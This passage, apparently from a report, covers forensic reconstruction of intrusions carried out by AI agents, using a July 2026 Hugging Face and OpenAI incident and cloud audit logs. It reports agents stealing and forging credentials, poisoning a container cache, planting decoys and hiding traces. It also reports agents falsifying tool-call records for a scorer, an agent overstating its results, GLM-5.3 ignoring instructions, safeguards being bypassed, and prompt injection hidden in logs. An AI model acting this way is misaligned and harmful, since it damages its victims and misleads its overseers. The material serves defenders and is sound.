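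Time zones can make an entry wrong even when the model copied everything correctly. In the phone study, one database stored a time as 1617477858090, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, which corresponds to 19:24:18 UTC on 3 April 2021. The prompt asked for a readable time without specifying a zone, and the extracted entry reads "03 April 2021 15:24:18". This is correct for the eastern United States, but the entry has no time zone, so anyone who combined it with server logs in UTC would place the event four hours too early. A script can do this conversion reliably and keep the original number beside the result.

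A device's clock can also be wrong. In one of their test's searches, Studiawan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find the Windows events that record changes to the system time. They didn't ask it to work out which later timestamps the changes had affected, which is harder. All the traces came from one machine, so the test also didn't involve reconciling several clocks.

Merging events can create a false entry from true ones. If a model combines a failed login at 03:10 with a successful one at 03:40, it can report a successful login at 03:10. Two of Khatiwala and colleagues' 26 merged records were wrong, but two of the extracted items were already wrong before merging, so merging may have added no errors. The risk is probably greater with agent logs, where dozens of near-identical attempts may differ only in whether they worked.

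A model may fill gaps because of how it is prompted. Khatiwala and colleagues told GPT-4 to refine values by "correcting inconsistencies". In their worked example, the email address in the database row begins "heisenbergercarro", but the extracted address begins "heisenbergcarro" and has a confidence of 10 out of 10. The paper spells the original address both ways, so the researchers may have made the mistake. Either way, somebody searching other evidence for the second address would not find the first. Telling the model to copy values exactly and put any suggested correction in a separate field would preserve both.

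Other prompts presuppose an answer. Studiawan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find suspicious events in a session that was mostly harmless, and Das and colleagues asked for a forensic report on a phone with nothing to report. Neither study compared these requests with neutral ones, so the effect of their wording is unknown. The clearest evidence that wording matters still comes from Jajodia and colleagues' port-scan question, where rewording changed a model's answer.

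### Remedies and their measured effects

Giving the model an exact rule or a working program had the largest measured effect. In Studiawan and colleagues' test, it raised two of ChatGPT's scores from under 0.15 to either nearly 1 or higher than any other. This is the only remedy for which these studies report results with and without it on the same evidence. It works because the model no longer has to make the judgment, so investigators can use it only when they can already specify what they are looking for.

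Telling a model to use only the supplied evidence is easy, but it does not prevent all unsupported claims. In Das and colleagues' test, more than a quarter of the claims went beyond the evidence or contradicted it despite such an instruction. The researchers did not compare these reports with any written without the instruction, so it may have prevented many other errors or hardly any. They also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes output less random, but the models still made unsupported claims.

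Another remedy is retrieval, the filtering by search described earlier. *Advancing Cyber Incident Timeline Analysis Through Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* presents GenDFIR, a retrieval system that Loumachi, Ghanem and Ferrag built and tested on simulated incidents written up as case documents. Such documents make retrieval fairly easy because somebody has already gathered the evidence. Retrieval should reduce omissions when a log is too long to read at once, but it is less likely to stop a model from overinterpreting what it reads. The models in Das and colleagues' test already had all the relevant records and reported every required fact, so better retrieval could not have removed their unsupported claims.

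*ForensicLLM* (Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) describes a local model specialized for digital forensics. According to Das and colleagues' summary, the model answers forensic questions more correctly and attributes sources better, but hallucination is still a concern. Training on forensic material may help a model interpret a record by teaching it what that type of record usually means, but this general knowledge is not evidence of what happened in a particular case.

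Fixed output formats make errors easier to find but don't make the content more accurate. If each entry has separate fields for the time, source and event, a script can reject entries that have no source or a time outside the period of the log, but a model can still fill every field with false information. Strict formats also cause failures, such as the misplaced brackets in DFIR-Metric, so it is better to repair trivial formatting faults with a script than to discard the finding.

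Links to source records work best when a script creates them. In the phone study, a script attached an identifier to every row before GPT-4 read it, and every extracted item kept its identifier. When models wrote the citations themselves, between 0 and 89 percent were valid. A valid link can still point to a record that doesn't support the claim, as in RAPTOR's false accusation. Yun and colleagues found that models will also guess at a link when the evidence for it is missing.

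Confidence scores are the least convincing of these remedies. Khatiwala and colleagues excluded items that GPT-4 scored below 5, but do not report how many errors this removed. They found the false links only when they checked the graph against the competition's published solutions, which investigators of a real incident would not have.

Das and colleagues found the unsupported claims by checking all 612 by hand, but they did not measure how long this took. Practitioners have not settled how much of this checking is enough. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) led a working session at a digital forensics conference, where the questions included when a model's output can be trusted and how its error rate should affect a conclusion. They said AI might be useful for generating leads, sorting documents and helping with code. In all three uses, a person can discard a bad result before it becomes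 a finding.

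## Telling real impact from decoys and listing the credentials touched

Das and colleagues had to compare each claim with the evidence by hand. After an intrusion, scripts can do part of this work by comparing the agent's log with telemetry from the systems it attacked. If the agent's log contains a command to delete a server, the cloud provider's audit log should contain the request, the key that signed it and the outcome. Investigators can therefore check two of the results Hugging Face credited to its analysis model: the separation of real impact from decoys and the list of credentials touched.

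### Six states of an action

| State | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The agent issued a command, but the outcome is unknown | The command in the agent's log, with no usable record of the result |
| Failed | The target refused the request, or the action had no effect | A refusal or error in the target's records |
| Rehearsed | The agent tested or simulated the action without performing it | A test setting in the command and a matching code in the target's records |
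| Succeeded | The target returned data or changed as the command intended | A record of the data or the change, or the changed item itself |
| Claimed only | The agent reported a result that no other record supports | The agent's message, and a search of the records where the result should appear |
| Decoy | The agent acted in order to mislead investigators | Evidence of that purpose, such as a written plan |

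"Decoy" describes a purpose, while the other five states describe outcomes. If an agent creates an administrator account as a distraction, somebody still has to remove it. Investigators should therefore record outcome and purpose in separate columns and determine the outcome first.

They also need to specify what succeeded. An agent at OpenAI began trying on 9 July to make Artifactory store a malicious container image under a trusted name, so that another machine would run it. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any other workload pulled or ran the image. The evidence therefore establishes that the agent poisoned the image cache, but not that it ran code through the poisoned cache.

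A rehearsal is easy to confuse with the real action, especially when the action follows soon after. On 11 July an agent confirmed that the template injection could run a command on a Hugging Face worker, but did not run one. Soon afterwards an agent used the same technique to run the first known command there. A timeline that merged the two events would date the first code execution too early.

### Dry-run commands

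A dry run is a rehearsal that the target system supports. *dryRun*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a setting that checks whether the caller has permission for an operation without carrying it out. The response is always an error message: "DryRunOperation" if the caller has permission and "UnauthorizedOperation" if not. AWS's *DryRunOperationException* describes a similar error, which means the checks passed and nothing changed.

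An analysis model or script that treats every error as a failure will therefore misread a successful permission test. The agent learned that it could delete the servers, which matters even though it deleted none.

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, marks dry-run requests with the code "Client.DryRunOperation". In *CloudTrail*, a thread on AWS's user forum, a customer complains that these events are noise and asks how to remove them before they reach a monitoring system. One reply recommends keeping them in the original log and filtering them later. This is also better for investigators, because if they have only the filtered copy, a dry run looks like a command that never reached AWS.

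Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, observed that every destructive cloud command in the July attack was a dry run. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports his view that the agent was mapping out what it could do and was not trying to break things. That interpretation is reasonable, but a dry run with a stolen key still uses the key, so the same log entry belongs on both the list of dry runs and the list of used credentials.

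### Why a decoy requires evidence of intent

A decoy, a failed attempt and a pointless repetition can leave identical records. The July agents probably repeated themselves and issued malformed commands because they lost track of their work, though this could look like an attempt to hide other activity. A large volume of such records is therefore weak evidence of a decoy.

The best evidence that an action was a decoy is a plan in the agent's reasoning or messages, or an instruction from the person who ran it. Circumstantial evidence can also help. For example, if an agent repeatedly tries a password it already knows to be invalid, starting just before it copies a database and stopping just after, a distraction is a plausible explanation, though a fault in its program could produce the same pattern.

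Hiding evidence is also different from planting a decoy. Swarm traces reports that the July agents tried to remove traces of their work, but this does not establish that they also planted false ones. Wijk and colleagues did find falsified tool-call records, but the agents meant them for the automatic scorer.

The right label for a failed action with no evidence of its purpose is "failed, purpose unknown." Mistaking a real attempt for a decoy is more dangerous than the reverse, because investigators may stop looking at it.

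Defenders use decoys too. A commentary published by SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An agent might therefore report stealing an administrator key without recognizing that the key is fake and grants no access.

### When the agent reports a success

Agents also report successes that never happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations in September 2025, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work but often overstated what it had found. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries.

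The agent also kept files listing the services it had discovered and the credentials it had collected. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to validate every result the agent claimed, and investigators who recover such files would have to do the same before using them as an inventory of the damage. Anthropic doesn't say how many claims were false, so the report shows that false claims occur but not how often, and newer models may behave differently.

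Investigators should treat such claims as leads and look for each credential in the records of the service that issued it. Talos's scripts similarly separated a scanner's reports from confirmed break-ins. A failed credential isn't enough reason to dismiss a claim, because the agent may have copied it incorrectly or it may have expired, and the place where the agent found it may still be exposed.

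### Eight log entries checked against CloudTrail

The log below is invented. In it, an agent has stolen key A, which belongs to a company's AWS account.

| | Agent's log | CloudTrail | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 `get-caller-identity` → account number | GetCallerIdentity, key A, no error | Succeeded |
| 2 | 10:05 `create-user backup-svc` → AccessDenied | CreateUser, key A, AccessDenied | Failed |
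| 3 | 10:09 `terminate-instances --dry-run` → error | TerminateInstances, key A, Client.DryRunOperation | Rehearsed |
| 4 | 10:14 `get-secret-value prod/db` → output missing | GetSecretValue, key A, no error | Succeeded |
| 5 | 10:20 `create-snapshot` → timeout | CreateSnapshot, key A, ID of new snapshot | Succeeded |
| 6 | 10:26 `s3 cp s3://crm/customers.csv .` → output missing | No record; logging of file reads was off | Attempted |
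| 7 | 10:31 Message: "Got admin key B, full access" | No request signed with key B | Claimed only |
| 8 | 10:33 Script sends 200 `delete-bucket` requests in a test account; reasoning: "keep responders busy here" | 200 DeleteBucket requests, all AccessDenied | Decoy, failed |

A script joins the two logs by matching each command to a CloudTrail record with the same key and operation at nearly the same time. If the agent's log includes the request ID that AWS assigned, the script can match on the ID alone. This is especially useful when an agent repeats a command within seconds, because the script could otherwise attach one attempt's result to another.

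The snapshot in entry 5 exists, although the entry looks like a failure in the agent's log. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes a response field that appears for actions that create, update or delete something. Here the field contains the snapshot's ID, so an investigator can find the snapshot and check whether anybody shared it with an outside account. In entry 4, CloudTrail shows that the agent read the database password, although the output is missing from the agent's log.

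Entry 6 is still listed as an attempt because CloudTrail could not have recorded a successful download. By default, CloudTrail records management events, which AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* defines as operations on the resources in an account. The default settings leave out reads of individual files and, according to AWS's *Logging network activity events*, network activity events. Investigators have to check which kinds of logging were on at the time before treating a missing record as evidence that nothing happened.

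Nobody used key B in entry 7, at least in this account, but the agent may still have it. It could have read the key from a file on a server, which CloudTrail doesn't record. If the key exists, it belongs on the credential list as possibly exposed. The search for its use also has to cover every region. AWS's guide to CloudTrail investigations describes an attacker who failed to create a user in one region and later ran an AI model in another.

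A script can assign the first six states if someone specifies which logging was on. The last two depend on the meaning of the agent's text, so an analysis model is useful for those. For example, without the sentence about keeping responders busy, entry 8 would look like just 200 failed requests. A person can then check the model's reading against the quoted message.

AWS's guide also recommends sorting events by whether they only read information, to separate reconnaissance from actions with real impact. This works poorly for stolen credentials, because stealing one can be just a read. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the identity-security company Delinea, divides the agents' route through Hugging Face into twelve steps and counts ten of them as reads. In the invented log, sorting this way would group entry 4, the theft of the database password, with the harmless lookups.

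### Why most alarms may be false

A real log has far more than eight entries, and a model that flags harmful actions in it faces the same problem as a transcript scanner looking for a rare behavior. Suppose 40 of 17,600 actions were harmful, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest. These rates are illustrative. They would give the following results:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
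|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 176 | 214 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 17,384 | 17,386 |
| Total | 40 | 17,560 | 17,600 |

Of the 214 alarms, 38 are genuine, a precision of about 18 percent. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.2 percent of the other actions.

The classifier would still save a lot of work. At five minutes each, a person could check the 214 alarms in about 18 hours, while reading the full log would take weeks. But reporting all 214 as damage without checking them could overstate the harm.

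Checking the alarms against audit records would remove many false ones, such as dry runs and refused requests. If it removed 90 percent of them and kept all 38 genuine ones, precision would rise to about 68 percent. The check would not find the two harmful actions that the classifier missed. To find those, investigators have to start from the audit records, list every successful change and secret read made with the stolen keys, and look for any that the classifier did not flag.

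The calculation treats each action separately, but agents repeat commands. One misunderstood command that an agent ran 100 times could account for most of the false alarms, and a person could then dismiss them together. The two missed actions could also be the same command run twice.

### Exposed, read, copied and used

For credentials, investigators need to distinguish four levels of contact, which leave different evidence.

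| Level | Meaning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The agent could have read the credential | Permissions and stored secrets on every machine the agent reached |
| Read | A system returned the credential to the agent | Tool results, and audit logs of the system that stored it |
| Copied | The agent saved it or sent it elsewhere | Uploads, messages, files and network records |
| Used | The agent presented it to a system | Login and audit records of the system that accepted or refused it |

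Elastic recommends combining records from individual machines with audit logs from the cloud and from Kubernetes, the software that manages Hugging Face's clusters. The machine records can show an agent collecting credentials, and the audit logs can show it using them. Evidence of collection is often incomplete. Delinea points out that environment variables, a common place to keep passwords, have no audit trail. On 11 July an agent also used a flaw that made a worker return a piece of its memory, which could have contained secrets that don't appear in any log.

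A list of only the credentials the agents used would omit most of those that need replacing. Delinea traces most of the later campaign to two keys, one for the company's private network and one for its cluster-access system, but the agents obtained those two along with 134 others in a single read, and all 136 needed replacing.

Copying a credential matters because it gives other agents or people access. One OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the agents' message board. Other agents put encrypted copies of production secrets in public places, and separate evaluation runs downloaded and decrypted them. An investigator who followed only the first agent would have missed the later uses.

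### Matching credentials that look different

The same password may appear under different names in an environment variable, a settings file and a decoded payload. Investigators can match these copies with a script that hashes every secret in the company's inventory and every possible secret in the evidence, then finds the hashes that appear in both lists. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret key, is safer than an ordinary one, because anyone who obtained a list of ordinary hashes could recover short passwords by hashing likely guesses.

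An extra space or line break changes the fingerprint, so the script has to remove these first. The script also can't match part of a key.

Encoding is a bigger problem, as Hugging Face found when it first searched its log. A key may be split between two pieces of a payload, so scripts have to reassemble the pieces before decoding them, then search the result for secrets and further layers of encoding. Even this would have missed a technique used in July, when an agent made a third-party screenshot service display data from a Hugging Face server, encoded as an image, and recovered cloud-storage credentials from the picture. A text search cannot find a credential in an image, so somebody has to repeat the agent's decoding.

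An inventory does not list tokens that an agent creates. In July the agents used a stolen identity to request new tokens that were valid for 24 hours. Once a token expires, nobody needs to replace it, but the credential used to request it may still work. Each token's entry in the credential list should therefore name the credential used to request that token. The agents also used the private-network key to enroll devices 181 times, and replacing a key like this may not disconnect devices that have already joined.

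A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token because its holder can create valid tokens at will, so revoking individual tokens doesn't stop them. On 13 July, agents obtained the signing key for OpenAI's Artifactory service. Six days later, agents running on a different model found key material and code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left behind, created a new administrator token and regained control.

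If a service keeps a list of the tokens it has issued, it can identify a forged token, even a valid one, because the token won't be on the list. Delinea's argument that detection has nothing to work with when a forged token is valid is too strong in that case. Without such a list, forged tokens are hard to trace. The July accounts differ on what the agents did with them. According to Delinea's summary of the Hugging Face report, the agents were only seen using forged tokens to read their own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Hugging Face may not have recognized that token as forged, or the two companies may have classified the account differently.

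The SIABench scores on stolen credentials are only a rough guide to how well models can list every credential an agent touched. The questions were about particular thefts, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still leave credentials out of the list.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

Investigators can estimate how many credentials they have missed by comparing two lists made from different evidence. In an invented example, an analysis model finds 90 credentials in the agent's log, scripts find 80 in audit records, and 72 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 credentials.

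The scripts found 72 of the model's 90, or 80 percent. If they also found 80 percent of all touched credentials, their 80 entries imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ entries on both = (90 × 80) ÷ 72 = 100

About two credentials are therefore missing from both lists. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from zero to about five.

The method assumes that a credential's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. In practice, some credentials are easy to find by any method and others are hard, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose another 20 credentials appear only in encrypted payloads that nobody has decoded, and their use left no audit record. Neither list can include them, so the formula still gives 100, but the true total is 120 and 22 credentials are missing from both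 lists.

Two models reading the same log are especially likely to miss the same items, as the banking test suggests. Lists from different kinds of evidence are better, but they can still have the same omissions. For example, a password that an agent read from an environment variable and never used might be absent from both the recovered agent log and the audit records. Because of such omissions, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

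Bad matching causes the opposite error. If the script failed to recognize six of the 72 shared credentials because they had different names in the two lists, the overlap would fall to 66 and the estimated total would rise to 109. False entries also raise the estimate, so investigators should check both lists before using the formula.

### Replacing everything that was exposed

Responders often replace every exposed credential, whether or not they have evidence that the agent read it. Hugging Face replaced its own credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

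Suppose a company has 1,000 credentials, an agent touched 100 of them, and the investigators' list has a recall of 90 percent, so it includes 90 of those 100. If the company replaces only the credentials on the list, ten that the agent touched will still work, and the agent may need only one. Replacing all 1,000 removes that risk but includes 900 unnecessary replacements, which would take 225 hours at 15 minutes each.

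Replacing credentials can also cause outages, because every program that uses a credential needs the new one before the old one stops working. Replacing signing keys is particularly disruptive. Delinea describes it as a coordinated change that breaks things across an organization, which is why teams put it off. Users may have to log in again, and services that still trust the old key will reject new tokens.

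Responders have to remove the agent's access to a server before they finish replacing credentials, because an agent that still has access can read the new password as easily as the old one. A powerful key that the agent is already using has to be replaced immediately, and may need replacing again once the agent's access is removed. The credential list helps responders decide what to replace first, even when they plan to replace everything.

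Replacing a credential also does not undo what the agent already did with it, including reading data. For each credential, investigators need to search the records of the systems it opened, from the earliest moment the agent could have read it until it was revoked. Hugging Face did this for an internal database that the agents had entered with a stolen password. According to Delinea, the database's audit log contained no writes from the compromised machines during the intrusion, and network records showed no bulk extraction.

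## Self-hosted models for incident analysis

Some credentials in an agent's log may still work when investigators start to read it, and sending the log to an outside company creates another copy of them. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It had first tried leading models through commercial services, and it originally switched because those services blocked its requests, not for confidentiality.

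### Blocked requests and live credentials

Reconstructing an intrusion means giving a model large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traffic from the intruder's control channel. Hugging Face wrote that the model providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Its disclosure does not name the providers or the models.

A hosted model may refuse a request, or a separate classifier run by the provider may block it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls these model-level and system-level safeguards. A downloaded model runs without the provider's classifiers, but the refusals trained into it remain. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten long exploit-writing tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose, so it would probably accept most forensic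 work. Anyone with the weights can also modify the model to remove its refusals.

Other investigators have had the same problem. OpenAI's filters slowed Wijk and colleagues until the company lifted the restrictions, and GPT-5 refused the SIABench tasks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code. None of these accounts gives a refusal rate, so responders can't predict how much of a log a hosted model would refuse to analyze.

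OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards on the attacking agents for its tests, so they had fewer restrictions. Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. This is reasonable, since a filter that let through anyone claiming to be a responder would also let through attackers.

Masking the credentials before sending a log to a provider would only partly solve the confidentiality problem. A script can replace the secrets it recognizes with placeholders, but a plain search of Hugging Face's log found only a quarter of the secrets that the company eventually identified. The others would have gone to the provider in encoded form, and decoding them was part of the analysis. Hugging Face also didn't know at that point whose model had attacked it, and an investigator in that position could send the evidence to the company responsible for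 the attack.

### Hardware, memory and cost

In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on Hugging Face's site, Boudier (2026) urges security teams to prepare their own model before they need it. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and so benefits from this advice, but the hardware requirements support it, since few companies have a suitable server idle.

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8*. The memory they occupy is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Eight Nvidia H200 processors have about 1,128 GB of memory in total, according to *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the cloud vendor ThakiCloud.

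| Version | Bytes per parameter | Memory for parameters | Left on eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 1,506 GB | Does not fit |
| 8-bit | 1 | 753 GB | 375 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 377 GB | 751 GB |

These figures are approximate, and real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors.

The server needs the remaining memory for its cache, which holds intermediate results for every token in every open session, so a longer context leaves room for fewer sessions at once. ThakiCloud sets the context to 131,072 tokens for typical work and gives 1,048,576 as the maximum. At 500 tokens per entry, investigators would have to split a log of 17,600 entries into at least 68 parts at the lower setting and nine at the higher one. The higher setting would separate fewer commands from their results. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, advertises a "solid" context of a million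 tokens for long tasks in general, but finding one password in a million tokens of failed commands is a more specific test.

vLLM's *GLM 5.2* is a recipe for running the model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It splits the 8-bit version across eight processors in one machine.

aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project of the research institute imec, gives an idea of the speed. On eight newer B200 processors, GLM-5.2 handled up to 24 sessions at once. With 16 sessions it produced about 170 tokens a second in total. At that rate, writing 200 tokens about each of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions would take nearly six hours. This fits the company's claim to have finished in hours, although the disclosure does not describe its hardware.

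Smaller organizations have cheaper options, but less evidence supports them. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's desktop DGX Spark machines, but gave no figures for speed or accuracy. Four of these machines, with 128 GB of memory each, could hold a 4-bit version of the model but not an 8-bit one. In aistack's tests, a smaller model that fits on a single processor solved about a third of 64 programming tasks, while GLM-5.2 solved 40.

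aistack concluded that buying hardware probably won't save money, and that data which cannot leave the building is a better reason to do it. Incident analysis is an especially expensive use because the server is needed so rarely. Suppose an eight-processor server rents for $40 an hour. A week of analysis would cost $6,720, but keeping the server ready all year would cost about $350,000. A company could use the server for other work and reassign it in an emergency, or arrange in advance to rent one. Renting puts the evidence in somebody else's data center, though the investigator still controls the model and the storage.

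### Isolating the analysis

The analysis server should not share accounts or credentials with the systems under investigation. In July the agents had administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's clusters, and an intruder with such rights could read or alter an analysis running there.

The evidence is also a risk, because the attacker wrote much of it. A log may contain text that works as an instruction to the analysis model, like the issue title an attacker used to take over Cline's agent. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the hosted American models. CAISI did not test instructions hidden in attack logs, where strange commands are normal.

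Blocking all outgoing connections from the server stops a hijacked analysis agent from sending credentials to anyone, but the agent could still write a false finding.

vLLM's sample command needs changing before anyone uses it for evidence. It starts the server in a privileged container, which has almost full control of the host machine, and opens a network port. The scripts that an analysis model writes to decode payloads should run in a separate container with no such privileges. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) points out that local hosting makes the operator responsible for access control, logging and monitoring. A team in the middle of an incident will have little time to set these up.

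### What quantization does to a model

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In its simplest form, it rounds a parameter w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

stored value = s × round(w ÷ s)

Suppose the parameters range from −0.7 to 0.7. Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the values are 0.1 apart and a parameter of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. Eight bits can represent −127 to 127, so the values are about 0.0055 apart and the same parameter is rounded to 0.231. FP8 and NVFP4, the 8-bit and 4-bit formats available for GLM-5.2, space their values unevenly, but they also work by rounding.

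Nobody can predict from the rounding errors alone how much worse the model's answers will be, so this has to be measured. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI checked for a loss of quality by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on a mathematics competition.

This is good evidence that the 8-bit version reasons about as well as the original on short questions, but weak evidence about how well it analyzes logs, because neither test requires a model to copy a 40-character key exactly or connect two entries 100,000 tokens apart. CAISI's GPQA score also had a margin of error of two percentage points, which could hide a small loss. vLLM's recipe quantizes the cache as well as the parameters, so the model's stored representation of the log is less precise.

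CAISI did not test 4-bit versions of GLM-5.2. ThakiCloud acknowledges that they lose some precision but gives no measurements, so we don't know how quantization affects the model's accuracy on long logs. Investigators who choose a 4-bit version to save memory risk less accurate results and would have to measure the effect themselves. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't specify which version the company ran.

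### Attack skill and forensic accuracy

Most security tests of open-weight models measure how well they attack. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
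| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The hosted models were clearly better on the practical tasks, but CAISI tested them with their system-level safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers have to use them with the safeguards on, so the models can't help them with material that the safeguards block.

The two attack scores are weak evidence of forensic accuracy. Writing an exploit requires a model to invent something that works, while investigating an incident requires it to recognize what someone else did and whether it worked. A model could be poor at the first task and good at the second. PortBench is a little more relevant, because analysis models write scripts to decode and sort evidence.

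There is less direct evidence on investigative work, but it is more favorable to open-weight models. According to eWeek, tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry found GLM-5.2 competitive on specific tasks in detecting vulnerabilities and investigating security data. In Das and colleagues' phone study, the only hosted model ranked between a large open-weight model and a small one. The procedure also matters a great deal, since Deng and colleagues' method roughly tripled GLM-5.2's success at finding the decisive error in failed agent runs.

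Specialized training can help a small model with narrower tasks. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a system built on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on logs from 68,000 incidents, paired with suitable responses. The system looks up current information about the threats named in a log, proposes several responses, uses the model to simulate the result of each and picks the one with the shortest expected recovery. Its recovery times were up to 22 percent shorter than those of leading models of the time. But the system plans what to do next, and a good plan to isolate a server doesn't require an accurate account of everything the intruder did there.

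### GLM-5.3 and broken instructions

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security company Irregular later ran the model through 13 simulated attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it also measures attack skill.

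Irregular's tests of how GLM-5.3 follows instructions are more relevant to investigators. In one evaluation, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, which no rule prohibited. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to output memorized code, but it repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Scoring only those answers would have overstated how well the model performed.

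Investigators give a similar instruction when they tell a model to use only the supplied evidence. If an attacker copies a well-known exploit but changes the address it contacts, a model that fills in the code from memory could report the original address, and the finding would look plausible. Irregular didn't test this situation, and Pogorelec gives no rate for the violations. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorized code. Its results don't show a fault in Hugging Face's reconstruction, which used the earlier GLM-5.2, but they support Irregular's advice to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access.

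Anthropic's researchers criticized GLM-5.3 for a different reason, its weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the finding is consistent with Irregular's. Weak safeguards make the model more convenient for a responder, though they also increase the danger to the public. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that its capabilities can help defenders.

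### The case for hosted models

Hosted models are usually more capable and much faster. Judging by aistack's timings, GLM-5.2 took five or six times as long over a programming task as Claude through Anthropic's service. Providers can also supply far more computing power at short notice, so Wijk and colleagues could reread their transcripts much faster than any single eight-processor server would allow. The advantage in capability is less certain. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, solved 86.4 percent of aistack's tasks, compared with 62.5 percent for both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, although some of the tasks may have been in K3's training data. K3 is also too large to run on the server that aistack used for GLM-5.2.

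Verified-access programs address the refusals more directly. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing restrict the companies' most cyber-capable models to approved users, SC Media reports. A provider that already knows a customer is a defender doesn't have to guess from the content of each request. Participants in Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding vulnerabilities takes place before an attack, and approval for that work does not guarantee that a model will process a log full of stolen keys and live exploits. Responders would have to enroll and test realistic material in advance, just as they would have to set up a local model.

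After the July incident, OpenAI published a playbook for what it calls a Defense Factory and an open letter, with 156 signatories, calling for investment in AI-powered defense. Hugging Face said it was giving feedback to the providers whose models had blocked its work. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has since changed what incident responders may submit.

A contract can protect evidence by limiting how long the provider keeps it, who may read it and whether the provider may train on it. Exceptions that allow staff to review suspected abuse matter here, because attack payloads are likely to trigger one. A contract also gives the customer a claim for damages if the provider mishandles the evidence, which a company that mismanages its own server does not have. But the customer still has to replace any credentials that leak.

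Access to a hosted model can disappear at short notice. In June 2026, about 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse its ban on Anthropic's Fable 5, arguing that it disarmed defenders (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The model was back by 1 July, eight days before the first action in Hugging Face's recovered log. It had a new classifier that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocked the jailbreak that led to the restrictions (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Defenders would also need to know how much legitimate work the classifier blocks.

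### Concerns about where a model comes from

Z.ai is based in Beijing, and some organizations hesitate to give sensitive evidence to a Chinese model. Hosting the model locally on an isolated server removes the most concrete risk, that the evidence reaches Z.ai. Z.ai also cannot change or withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded.

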